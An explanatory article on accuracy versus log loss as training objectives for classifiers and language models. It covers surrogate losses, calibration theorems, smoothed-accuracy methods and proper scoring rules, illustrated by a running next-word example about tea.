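# Accuracy and log loss as training objectives: what classifiers and language models learn from each

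## What a fixed training objective is

In machine learning, engineers give a program many adjustable values, called parameters, instead of writing out the rules it should follow. The program is called a model. The engineers then run a procedure that changes the parameters, example by example, to improve one number, the objective function. Whether a change counts as an improvement depends only on this number, so the choice of number matters a great deal.

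Accuracy and log loss are two possible training objectives. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's single chosen answer is right. Log loss is a penalty that depends on the probability the model gave to what actually occurred. It was the training objective for GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT. The two measures can disagree widely, even in a very small example, although a model that is usually right ought to give high probabilities to right answers.

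Higher is better for some objectives, such as accuracy, and lower is better for others, such as log loss. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this difference as only a convention, because flipping an objective's sign turns one kind into the other. An objective that training tries to lower is called a loss.

### The training loop

Training begins with a data distribution, the probabilities with which inputs and outputs occur in the source of the examples. Engineers can't observe this distribution directly. They only have a sample from it, called the training set, such as photographs labeled with the animals they show, house sales with their prices, or pages of text. They want the model to have a low average loss over the whole distribution, but they can only compute this average over the sample.

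The computer then repeats a short cycle. It takes a small batch of examples, runs the model on them and computes the average loss of the predictions. For every parameter it works out which way the loss would move if that parameter changed slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient. Finally it moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

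Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss on the batch, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. This method is called gradient descent.

*Dive into Deep Learning* includes a small example whose result can be checked against a known rule. The book's code generates 1,000 examples from the rule (output = 2x₁ − 3.4x₂ + 4.2, plus a little random noise). The model has three parameters, which start at or near zero, and the loss is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs. With batches of 32 examples, three passes through the data take 96 steps, after which the parameters are about 1.91, −3.15 and 3.97. The training code had no access to the rule and moved the parameters towards its values only by reducing the squared error. Large language models are trained with the same kind of loop, but have billions of parameters.

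A low loss on the training set does not guarantee a low loss on fresh examples. The textbook compares this to a student memorising the practice questions and then doing badly in the exam. Engineers therefore set aside some examples as a test set and never train on them.

### From scores to probabilities

Accuracy and log loss both apply to classification, the task of choosing among a fixed list of categories. Engineers usually have a classifier give a probability to each category, because models that output only a category, such as "cat" or "dog", are hard to optimise.

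The network does not produce those probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one score per category, a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. For example, if only "hot", "cold" and "sweet" ever follow the words "The tea was", and a model gives them logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1. These sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

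Because the probabilities of all possible next words sum to 1, raising one word's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) identifies this as how standard language model training lowers the probability of wrong words. The loss contains no separate penalty for them, so their probability falls because the right word's probability rises.

The tea example is already a small language model. A full-scale model, as described in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), condenses the text so far into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by a matrix to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary typically contains tens of thousands of them. Next-word prediction is therefore "classification over the entire vocabulary" (*When can Optimally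 Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, 2026). *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also notes that the loss closely resembles the one used to classify images.

When words are treated as categories, log loss ignores any distance between them. This suits a vocabulary, where neighbouring entries can have unrelated meanings, but it also means that the model gets no credit for near misses. If the text continues with "hot", the loss is the same whether the model placed the rest of its probability on "warm" or on "purple".

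A next-word predictor can also serve as an ordinary classifier. In its 2018 post on the first GPT model, OpenAI described adding the word "very" to the end of a sentence from a film review and checking whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. With no training on the task, the model classified about 80% of the reviews correctly, on a par with classic baselines.

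### Where the labels come from

In supervised learning, every example has an input and a label, which is the right answer. The label may already be on record, such as whether a patient died within the year, or people may have to add it by hand. In unsupervised learning there are no labels, and the program looks for structure in the data, for instance by sorting photographs into groups of similar images. Self-supervised learning lies between the two, because the labels come from the data itself. The program hides part of the data and trains the model to predict that part from the rest.

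Language models get their labels in this last way. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) describes the labels as the input text shifted by one token. "The tea was hot" gives three examples: "The" with the label "tea", "The tea" with the label "was", and "The tea was" with the label "hot". The first word isn't used as a label because nothing comes before it. Developers often put a special marker at the start of each document so that the first word has a context too.

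The procedure has no settled name. OpenAI called it unsupervised in 2018 because nobody had labelled the text. *Diversity or Precision?* presents it as supervised because every context comes with a correct next token. The textbook classes a similar task, filling in hidden words, as self-supervised learning. The arithmetic is the same under all three names, but "self-supervised" is the most informative because it indicates that the answers come from the text itself.

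The method appealed to OpenAI because it removes the bottleneck of human labelling, so training can grow with the supply of raw text and computing power. The drawback is that the "right answer" is only what some writer happened to put next. An annotator who labels an X-ray is at least trying to be correct, while the writer of a web page may not be. The same 2018 post warned that books and internet text do not contain complete or even accurate information about the world.

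### Objective and metric

People can train a model on one number and judge it by another. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, defines a metric as a number that you care about, whether or not the algorithm optimises it directly, and an objective as a metric that the algorithm tries to optimise. The survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) instead separates loss functions, which guide training, from performance metrics, which evaluate the model afterwards. Zinkevich's version is more useful here because one number can serve both purposes. Researchers train language models on log loss and also report it as a measure of quality.

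Teams often can't train a model directly on what they care about because they can't measure it. A company may want its users to be happy but record only whether they clicked. Zinkevich advises training on a simple, observable proxy, such as clicks. He expects other metrics to improve along with the proxy at first. For example, a site that optimises for clicks will probably also see people stay longer. This doesn't last forever, and a team that keeps improving its objective but repeatedly decides not to launch the result should probably revise the objective.

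Anyone with a labelled test set can measure accuracy, but gradient descent cannot easily improve it. Engineers therefore commonly train on a stand-in, called a surrogate loss, and keep accuracy as the metric.

### Fixed and learned objectives

Accuracy and log loss are both fixed objectives, which means engineers choose the formula before training and keep it the same throughout. A fixed objective can still be elaborate. For example, the method in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* trains the model to predict several further tokens as well as the next one, with a separate loss for each.

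A reward model, unlike a fixed objective, is learned from human judgements. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second network to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Developers may freeze the reward model during this last stage, but its scores still depend on what it learned from a limited set of judgements, and it can misrepresent them. For example, if the raters tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may score answers higher just for being longer. Log loss can't go wrong in this way because it is calculated directly from the probability the language model gave to the actual word. A correctness reward, which is 1 for an answer that a checker accepts and 0 otherwise, is also fixed as long as the checker applies a set rule.

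The data can change even when the formula for the loss is fixed. A loss depends on both the parameters and the examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* treats the examples as constant, which is reasonable within a single training run, but with other examples the same formula gives a different best model. A system that learns from past hiring decisions can pick up whatever injustice those decisions contained, even if nobody wrote injustice into the loss. Zinkevich describes a case from Google Play, the app store, where a table of data feeding the system had not been updated for six months. Refreshing the table alone raised the install rate by 2%.

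A model's own output can also change the data it learns from. When a recommender system promotes an item, sales of that item will rise, and if the system then learns from the sales figures, it will rate the item even higher. The formula stays the same while the data distribution changes. In the tea example, the probability of "sweet" also depends on the source of the text, and would surely be higher in a collection of menus from the American South.

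### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the data source is fixed, and in it "The tea was" is followed by "hot" 60% of the time, "cold" 30% and "sweet" 10%. After training, Model A assigns exactly these probabilities. Model B's logits for the three words are about 4.58, 0 and 0, so it assigns "hot" a probability of about 98%.

| Next word | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
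| hot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| sweet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

When they must output a single word, both models pick "hot", which is right 60% of the time, so both have an accuracy of 0.6. A bigger test set would not reveal a difference in accuracy, because they give the same answer every time. No other model could be more accurate from this context, since no other word comes up as often.

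But B is badly wrong about the tea. It gives "cold" a probability of 1%, although the word appears 30% of the time. We need some way to tell the two models apart.

One way is to generate text from each model by drawing every next word at random according to the model's probabilities. A will produce "cold" and "sweet" about as often as the source does, and B will hardly ever produce them.

People also use a classifier's probabilities to make decisions. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that, given a photograph of a mushroom, assigns a probability of 0.2 that it is a death cap, which is deadly. The mushroom is probably something else, but a 0.2 chance that it is deadly is too high to justify eating it. A classifier that reported 0.01 in the same situation would choose the same category and be just as accurate, but it would be a much worse guide to whether to eat the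 mushroom.

These differences can affect training only if the objective depends on the probabilities themselves, not just on which word is most probable. Log loss does, because it scores each model by the probability it gave to the word that came next. B has a lower loss than A when that word is "hot" and a higher loss when it is not, so which model has the lower loss overall depends on how steeply the loss rises as the probability falls.

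## Accuracy as a training target

Training needs a loss to lower, and accuracy turns into one easily. The 0-1 loss of an example is 0 if the model's chosen answer is right and 1 if it is wrong:

$$\ell_{0\text{-}1}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \arg\max_k z_k(x) = y \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here z_k(x) is the logit for class k on input x, and arg max returns the class with the highest logit. The average 0-1 loss over a set of examples is the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy.

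### Why the gradient is zero

Suppose a model still learning the tea example has logits of 1.79 for "cold", 1.10 for "hot" and 0 for "sweet". It chooses "cold" and is wrong 70% of the time. Raising the logit of "hot" to 1.11 would bring the model closer to choosing correctly, but it would still choose "cold", so its error rate wouldn't change. The error rate stays at exactly 70% until the logit of "hot" passes 1.79, then drops to 40% all at once.

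The error rate is therefore a step function of the parameters. Its gradient is zero on every step and undefined at the edges between steps. When the gradient is zero, the update rule leaves every parameter unchanged. A larger training set makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but they are still flat.

### Searching without gradients

A program could also search for a low error rate without gradients, for instance by trying changes and keeping the ones that help. Results from complexity theory suggest that no such search works well in general, even for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. Theorists call it a halfspace, because the threshold cuts the space of inputs in two. Known algorithms quickly find a halfspace that gets every training example right if one exists, but when none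 does, it is hard to find the one with the fewest mistakes.

*On the Difficulty of Approximately Maximizing Agreements* (Ben-David, Eiron and Long) proves that it is NP-hard even to find a halfspace whose accuracy is within a factor of 418/415 of the best. A fast algorithm for this would yield fast algorithms for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. If they are right, and the best halfspace classifies 41,800 examples correctly, no fast algorithm can guarantee to find one that classifies 41,600 correctly.

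The proof turns a logic puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "v₁ is true or v₂ is false", and the aim is to satisfy as many of them as possible. The proof is easiest to follow for monomials, which are rules that output yes only if every feature on a list has the required value. Each clause becomes five labelled examples. A monomial can get four of the five right if the matching solution to the puzzle satisfies the clause, and at most three if it does not. Any program that found a nearly best monomial would therefore nearly solve the puzzle, and even that was already known to be hard. The proof for halfspaces starts from the same puzzle but uses different examples.

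In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved that even when some monomial fits 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that gets 51% right. A halfspace that is 99% accurate must exist in this case, because a monomial is a special case of a halfspace. The same holds if 99% is replaced by any figure below 100%, and 51% by any figure above 50%. This is about as strong as such a result can be, since a program can get at least 50% right by always giving the more common answer.

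These are worst-case results, and ordinary data can be easier. Feldman and colleagues point out that efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces when the labelling errors are random, so the hardness comes from errors in the worst possible places. Ben-David and colleagues anticipated the objection that their examples are unrealistic, and answered that the examples are "nicely clustered", since in each of their hard training sets a ball separates the positive examples from the negative ones. But an engineer could then switch to a ball-shaped classifier. The results still rule out a fast method that works for every dataset, which is one reason people train on something other than the 0-1 loss.

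### The Bayes classifier

Suppose we knew the data distribution and could use any classifier, so we didn't need to search for one. After "The tea was", choosing "hot" has an expected 0-1 loss of 0.4, choosing "cold" has 0.7 and choosing "sweet" has 0.9. In general, choosing class k has an expected loss of 1 − P(k | x), so the best choice is the most probable class. The choice at one input does not affect the loss at any other, so choosing the most probable class at every input gives the lowest possible error rate.

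This rule is called the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes risk. In the tea example the Bayes risk is 0.4.

The Bayes classifier identifies only the most probable answer. Models A and B both match it, as would a model that gives "hot" 0.34 and the other two words 0.33 each, or one that ranks "sweet" above "cold" but still ranks "hot" first. The 0-1 loss also doesn't reward a model for distinguishing an input where the top answer is right 51% of the time from one where it is right 99% of the time, so a perfectly trained model could lack this information.

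### Surrogate losses

The usual way around the flat staircase is to replace it with a slope. This is easiest to see with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The model gives each input a single score f(x), and the sign of the score is its answer. The label times the score, y·f(x), is called the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and its size shows how far the score is from changing sign. The 0-1 loss depends only on whether the margin is positive. Common surrogate losses depend on its size as well:

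| Margin α | 0-1 loss | Hinge: max(0, 1 − α) | Logistic: ln(1 + e^−α) | Square: (1 − α)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 9 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |

Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from then on, so examples beyond that point no longer affect training. Logistic loss, which is log loss for two classes, keeps falling but never reaches zero. Square loss rises again after 1, so it penalizes a classifier for being very sure of a correct answer. A right answer with a margin of 3 gets the same loss as a wrong one with a margin of −1.

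All three curves are convex, meaning they never bend downwards. For a linear classifier, the average loss is then shaped like a single bowl, with no lesser dips where gradient descent could get stuck. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe remarked in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006) that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since returned, and their loss is not convex. Engineers still train them on these curves because the curves have a slope where the 0-1 loss has none.

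### When a surrogate gives the right classifier

Lowering a surrogate loss is only useful if it also leads to a low error rate. Bartlett and colleagues worked out when it does. Write R(f) for the error rate of a classifier f and R* for the Bayes risk. For a surrogate φ, write R_φ(f) for the average surrogate loss of f and R_φ* for the lowest average that any function can reach. Then, for every f and every data distribution,

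$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \;\le\; R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$$

where ψ is a function that depends only on the choice of surrogate. In words, the surrogate loss that a classifier could still shed puts a ceiling on the errors it could still avoid. With square loss, for example, ψ(θ) = θ². If a classifier's square loss is within 0.01 of the minimum, its error rate is within 0.1 of the Bayes risk. To guarantee an error rate within 0.01, training would have to bring the square loss within 0.0001. Hinge loss has ψ(θ) = θ, so there the two gaps shrink together.

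The theorem is useful when ψ is above zero for every θ above zero, because then driving the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to the Bayes risk. This is true exactly when the surrogate is "classification-calibrated", which means that at any input where one class is more probable than the other, the lowest expected loss among scores with the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest among all scores. For example, if the label is +1 with probability 0.6, the best score under square loss is 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.96. Among scores that are zero or negative, the lowest expected loss is 1, at a score of zero. The difference is 0.04, so square loss meets this condition at this input.

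Calibration is much quicker to check for convex losses. *Large margin classifiers*, an earlier conference paper by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe on the same theorem, showed that a convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero and its slope there is negative. That slope is −1 for hinge loss, −½ for logistic loss and −2 for square loss, so all three are calibrated.

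In the theorem, R_φ* is the lowest loss that any function can reach. Real training searches only the functions that one kind of model can represent, and the one with the lowest loss among them can be much less accurate than another. *EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) gives an example with three training points at −0.25, 0 and 0.25. The first two are negative and the last is positive. The model's score is x − b, so training can only move the threshold b. Any b between 0 and 0.25 classifies all three points correctly. But log loss is lowest at b = 0.7, and hinge loss is lowest anywhere from 0.75 to 1. At those thresholds, the model calls all three points negative and gets the positive one wrong.

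This happens because the scores cannot get any steeper. With the right threshold, all three margins are small, and raising the threshold reduces the log loss on the two negative points by more than it adds on the positive one. If training could also multiply the score by a weight, it could bring the log loss arbitrarily close to zero, but only with a threshold in the right place.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved bounds that apply to a restricted class H. For log loss, their result implies

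$$R(h) - R^*(H) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\big(R_{\log}(h) - R_{\log}^*(H) + M_{\log}(H)\big)} \;-\; M_{0\text{-}1}(H)$$

for every model h in H. Here the comparison is with the best model in the class, instead of the best function imaginable. If both M terms are zero, a model whose log loss is within 0.005 of the best in its class has an error rate within 0.1 of the best in its class. This holds for any number of answers and for a model that training has only partly optimised.

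The M terms, called minimizability gaps, appear because the model is restricted to H. M is the lowest average loss that a single model in H can reach, minus the average we would get if we could pick the best model in H for each input separately. In the threshold example, some b brings the log loss close to zero for each point, but the best single b leaves an average of about 0.56. A gap that size makes the square root greater than 1, so the bound is uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1. The gap disappears if H contains every function, and it should be smaller for a large neural network than for a single threshold, but its exact value depends on the data distribution, which is unknown. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) includes a bound of this kind for generalized cross-entropy, a family of losses that lie between log loss and the smoothed error rate described next.

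### Expected accuracy

Some researchers have tried to keep accuracy as the objective but smooth it. *On Expected Accuracy* (İrsoy, 2019) has the model draw its answer at random from its own probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable one. The chance of a right answer on a single example is then the probability p that the model gave to the correct label. The average of these probabilities is the expected accuracy, which changes smoothly with the parameters and so has a gradient.

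If the true probabilities are q_k and the model's are p_k, the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_k q_k \, p_k$$

Model A's expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and Model B's is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.592. Model A has the correct probabilities but gets the lower score. Because the formula is linear in the model's probabilities, moving one percentage point from "cold" to "hot" always adds 0.003, however much "hot" already has. The maximum is 0.6, which a model reaches only by giving "hot" a probability of 1. Ordinary accuracy is the same for A and B, but training on expected accuracy moves a model away from A and towards B. The same formula applies in reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, where the average reward is the probability that a sampled answer is right.

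Expected accuracy also proved hard to optimise. Its slope with respect to the label's logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The examples that the model gets most wrong therefore have little effect on the model, whereas log loss is steepest on those examples. İrsoy saw some merit in concentrating on close calls, because raising p from 0.45 to 0.55 can correct an answer, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 usually can't.

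İrsoy first trained a linear model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Expected accuracy ended up ahead of log loss on both training and test data, but only after a long early stretch with little progress. In one of ten repeat runs the model never got out of that stretch. The gradients were about a hundred times smaller than those of log loss, yet a learning rate a hundred times higher did not fix the problem. İrsoy therefore switched to a "leaky" version, which adds a tenth of the log loss:

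$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(p_i + 0.1 \ln p_i\big)$$

where p_i is the probability of the label on example i. This gives the worst examples a usable slope again. It also changes the ideal answer a little. In the tea example, the best probabilities under the leaky loss are about 0.90 for "hot", 0.08 for "cold" and 0.02 for "sweet", which is still much closer to B than to A.

On six small two-class datasets, a linear model trained on the leaky loss made significantly fewer errors than one trained on log loss in three cases and tied in the other three. The pure version was significantly worse than both on two of the six, and İrsoy dropped it from the later experiments. Those gave the following test accuracies:

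| Task | Log loss | Leaky expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.51% | 98.60% |
| Handwritten digits, 5% random labels | 98.23% | 98.39% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92.20% | 92.39% |
| Tagging parts of speech | 96.82% | 96.95% |
| Finding names in text | 97.36% | 97.37% |
| Finding names in text, 5% random labels | 97.12% | 97.37% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 48.94% | 48.55% |

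The differences on CIFAR-10, on sentiment and on names with clean labels were not significant. When İrsoy gave each training example a 5% chance of getting a random label, the name-finding model's score fell by 0.24 points under log loss but did not fall under the leaky loss. This makes sense because a good model gives a wrong label a very low probability, which log loss penalizes heavily. But the leaky loss's gains are small everywhere, and it is itself partly log loss.

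Mao and colleagues later tested the pure version on image networks, under the name "mean absolute error". They used the same network for every loss, picked the best of three learning rates for each, and averaged three runs. On CIFAR-10, the pure version reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 92.59% for log loss. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it reached 8.99%, compared with 70.93% for log loss.

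They offer two explanations. The first is that their bound for this loss multiplies the excess loss by the number of classes, so the guarantee weakens as classes are added, while the bound for log loss does not depend on the number of classes. The second is that they found the loss difficult to optimise. The second explanation seems more convincing for a result as bad as 8.99%. A bound only limits how bad the result can be, while a new network with a hundred classes gives each label a probability of about 0.01, where the slope p(1 − p) is nearly zero. İrsoy's model had stalled in the same way with only ten classes.

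### EXACT

In *EXACT*, Karpukhin and colleagues instead add random noise to the logits, and the model predicts the class with the highest noisy logit. Training raises the probability that this class is the right one. The amount of noise, σ, controls how smooth the objective is. A large σ blurs the steps in accuracy into a gentle slope, while a very small σ leaves the objective close to ordinary accuracy, including its flat stretches. So σ starts at 10 and shrinks during training, to 1 for neural networks and 0.01 for linear models. Letting gradient descent set σ made it shrink too quickly, and the model settled on a poor solution. The noise is removed after training. In the three-point example, this method puts the threshold at 0.125, which classifies all three points correctly.

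Too much noise flattens the objective again, so Karpukhin and colleagues cap the margins, much as hinge loss does. The gradients also grew exponentially during training, so their method divides them by a running average to keep the steps from getting too large.

Karpukhin and colleagues compared EXACT with log loss, hinge loss and a standard logistic regression program, using linear models on ten tabular datasets. EXACT had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on nine of the ten training sets but only six of the ten test sets. The standard program, which also minimises log loss, was best or tied on seven test sets. Much of EXACT's advantage in training accuracy disappeared on new data. İrsoy had raised the possibility that pushing scores well past the boundary, as the usual surrogates do, helps a model on new examples even though it does nothing for training accuracy.

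EXACT did better on the image datasets. It won 7 of 12 comparisons, across four datasets and three versions of gradient descent. With the version that gave the best results on CIFAR, it scored 96.73% on CIFAR-10, against 96.23% for log loss, and 82.68% on CIFAR-100, against 82.40%. Its accuracy never collapsed to anything like the earlier 8.99%, so a hundred classes are not in themselves an obstacle to training on a smoothed accuracy, and the method of smoothing makes a large difference.

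These gains are half a point or less, and they require extra computation that grows with the square of the number of classes. With a hundred classes, EXACT slowed the training of a large image network by 5.5%. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 500 times as many classes, so it would need about 250,000 times as much of this extra computation for each token.

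## Log loss and other proper scoring rules

Unlike EXACT, log loss stays affordable with a large vocabulary, because its cost grows only in proportion to the number of classes. For a single example, log loss is minus the logarithm of p_y, the probability that the model gave to the label y:

$$\ell_{\log}(p, y) = -\ln p_y$$

The loss is 0 if the model gave the label a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Halving the probability adds about 0.69 nats, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

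This is steep enough to separate the two models in the tea example:

| Next word | Frequency | Model A's loss | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 60% | 0.511 | 0.020 |
| cold | 30% | 1.204 | 4.605 |
| sweet | 10% | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| Average | | 0.898 | 1.854 |

Model B's losses on "cold" and "sweet" are so high that its average is 0.956 nats worse, a gap that accuracy cannot detect.

Adding log losses is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For ten sentences in which "hot" follows six times, "cold" three times and "sweet" once, Model A gives the exact sequence a probability of about 0.00013, and Model B gives it about 0.000000009, some 14,000 times lower. The model with the lowest total log loss is therefore the one that makes the observed data most probable. Statisticians call choosing a model this way maximum likelihood, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast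 evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes it as the most popular way to estimate a probability distribution.

### Why the true probabilities give the lowest loss

If the true probabilities are q_k and the model's are p_k, the expected log loss is −Σ q_k ln p_k, the cross-entropy. The proof that p = q minimises it needs only one fact about logarithms, which is that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p_k/q_k, multiplying by q_k and adding up over all answers gives

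$$\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\le\; \sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k p_k - \sum_k q_k = 0$$

Answers that never occur drop out of the sums, which can only lower the right-hand side. Rearranging the inequality gives −Σ q_k ln q_k ≤ −Σ q_k ln p_k. The left side is the expected loss of a model that uses the true probabilities, so no model can do better, and any model with different probabilities does worse.

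Adding and subtracting Σ q_k ln q_k splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy depends only on the source, so training can lower the expected log loss only by lowering the KL divergence, which is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. Model A's loss is 0.898 + 0, and Model B's is 0.898 + 0.956.

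Whether a log loss of 0.898 is good depends on the source. It is the best possible score for this one, but would be poor for a source where the next word is nearly always the same. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, urge care when comparing scores from different situations. The weather, for example, is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others.

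### Proper scoring rules

Log loss is one of a family. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Write S(p, q) for the expected loss of a forecaster who reports p when the outcomes follow q. The rule is proper if

$$S(q, q) \le S(p, q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters who want the best expected score have to report what they believe.

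The idea comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier was looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, and proposed the squared difference between the forecast and what occurred:

$$\ell_{\text{Brier}}(p, y) = \sum_k \big(\mathbf{1}[k = y] - p_k\big)^2$$

where **1**[k = y] is 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for all others. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule two years later.

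In 1971 Leonard Savage described a method that produces all the well-behaved proper rules, and Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous. For a single event that either happens or doesn't, the method starts with any curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends downwards throughout, like an arch. The loss for a forecast p is the height of the arch's tangent at p, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is q, the expected loss is the tangent's height at q. The tangent lies above the arch everywhere except where they touch, so the expected loss is lowest when p = q.

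Log loss comes from the concave curve −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the entropy, and the Brier score comes from the curve 2p(1 − p). When the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the extra expected loss is the gap at p between the curve and its tangent at q. This gap is the KL divergence for log loss and 2(p − q)² for the Brier score.

Accuracy also fits the recipe, but its arch has two straight sides that meet at 0.5. All forecasts above 0.5 have the same tangent, so they get the same score for a given outcome. Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their probabilities, but misreporting doesn't lower it either if the top answer stays the same.

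Expected accuracy is not proper, since it ranks Model B above Model A, which has the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the "linear score" and show how it fails using forecasts of a number that follows a standard bell curve. A forecaster who reports that curve has an expected score of about 0.28. One who claims that the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and never outside that range, has an expected score of about 0.38, although the number falls outside the range 62% of the time. Under log loss, the second forecaster's expected loss would be infinite.

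### Log loss and the Brier score on confident errors

Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so they agree on the ideal forecast. They differ in how they treat mistakes. With two possible answers, the losses are as follows:

| Probability given to what occurred | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.96 |
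| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.996 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 2.00 |

The Brier score can never exceed 2, so once a forecaster has called an event very unlikely, calling it a thousand times less likely barely increases the penalty if the event happens. Log loss has no upper limit. If an event happens after a model gave it one chance in a million, it adds as much loss as about 1,375 correct answers at 99% confidence.

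Whether log loss or the Brier score is the better choice depends on what people use the forecasts for. Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference in terms of yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold, such as taking an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 20%. A proper rule for a yes-or-no event can be written as a weighted sum of the losses from all such decisions. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while log loss weights a threshold q by 1/(q(1 − q)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Log loss is therefore better for deciding whether to eat a mushroom, where even a small chance of poison matters. But a few very unlikely events or wrong labels can dominate the average log loss.

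Log loss is also the only proper rule, up to rescaling and added constants, that depends solely on the probability given to what occurred, a 1979 result by José Bernardo that Gneiting and Raftery recount. Suppose the loss is some function s of that one probability. For honesty to be optimal, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not lower the expected loss when the stated probabilities q equal the true probabilities p, so q_k s′(q_k) has to be the same for every answer k. With three or more answers, this can hold for all possible probabilities only if s′(q) is a constant divided by q, which makes s a logarithm.

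Bernardo thought that only the probability near the true value should count toward a forecast's score. Atmospheric scientists have disagreed, because a forecast of 20 degrees is better than one of 35 when the temperature turns out to be 21.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect models differently, so the choice of rule matters even with unlimited data. Two more models of the tea source illustrate this. Model C gives "hot" only slightly more probability than any other word. Model D gives "hot" the right probability but gives "sweet" a probability close to zero.

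| Model | hot, cold, sweet | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.540 | 0.898 |
| B | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.777 | 1.854 |
| C | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.661 | 1.091 |
| D | 0.6, 0.3999, 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.560 | 1.502 |

Model A ranks first under both rules. The Brier score ranks D well ahead of C, but log loss ranks C ahead of D because D assigns a probability of 0.01% to a word that appears 10% of the time.

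### The gradient

Inserting the softmax formula into log loss gives ℓ = −z_y + ln Σ_j e^{z_j}, and the slope with respect to the logit z_k is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\log}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

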